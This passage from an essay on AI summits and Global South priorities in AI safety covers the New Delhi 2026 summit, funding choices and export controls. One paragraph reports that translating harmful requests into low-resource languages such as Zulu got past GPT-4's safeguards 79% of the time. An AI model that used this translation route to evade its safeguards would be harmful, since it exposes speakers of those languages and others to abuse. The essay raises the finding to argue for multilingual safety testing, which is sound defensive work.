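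Most of the universities and non-profits on the summit's guest list were British or North American, though the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also attended. Before the summit, more than 100 organizations, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter that it had marginalized the communities and workers AI affects most.

India hosted the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a Global South country. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, about three times as many as at Bletchley. Existential risk had dominated the discussions of risk at Bletchley, but only one of the seven working groups in New Delhi was on safe and trusted AI. The others covered topics such as inclusion, science and access to computing power.

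The Paris summit had already moved away from catastrophe a year earlier, which is a reason to doubt that Global South governments care less about the subject once they have more say. These governments may also have overestimated the conflict between safety and the benefits of AI. Brookings describes a common assumption that attention to safety delays the adoption of AI and so deprives these countries of its benefits. A government that believed this might avoid the subject even if it took the danger seriously.

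Governments do not always speak for their poorest citizens. An Indian minister who wants more data centres may share few interests with a farmer whose well those centres could drain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argues that fairer AI requires more representation and a better understanding of how risks and opportunities differ around the world.

### What would show that priorities had changed?

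Mentioning the Global South in a grant application is weaker evidence of the argument's influence than a decision that a funder or company would not have made without it. For example, a funder who had planned to spend $10 million on alignment might put some of it into oxygen equipment for African hospitals, which would help in many respiratory pandemics. Setting aside 1% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would have provided about $343,000.

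AI companies could test their models' safeguards in African languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time when an attacker could try several such languages. The same requests in English almost never worked. Testing in African languages would protect people who speak them and close a gap that attackers anywhere could use. Companies could also publish estimates of who would die in the disasters they consider, instead of only a total or a probability of extinction.

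Power over decisions is harder to measure than money. When the United States set limits on chip exports in 2025, more than 100 countries learned which tier they were in only after US officials had decided. If these countries could amend or block the next such rule, they would have more influence than attending a summit gives them. They might also use that power to oppose measures that the people most worried about extinction consider essential.

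If people in poor countries heard the full case for catastrophic risk and still ranked it below malaria, debt or the price of food, a funder who believed that extinction was likely could reasonably keep working to prevent it, since the ranking wouldn't change the probability. But that funder could no longer claim to be following the priorities of the poor.
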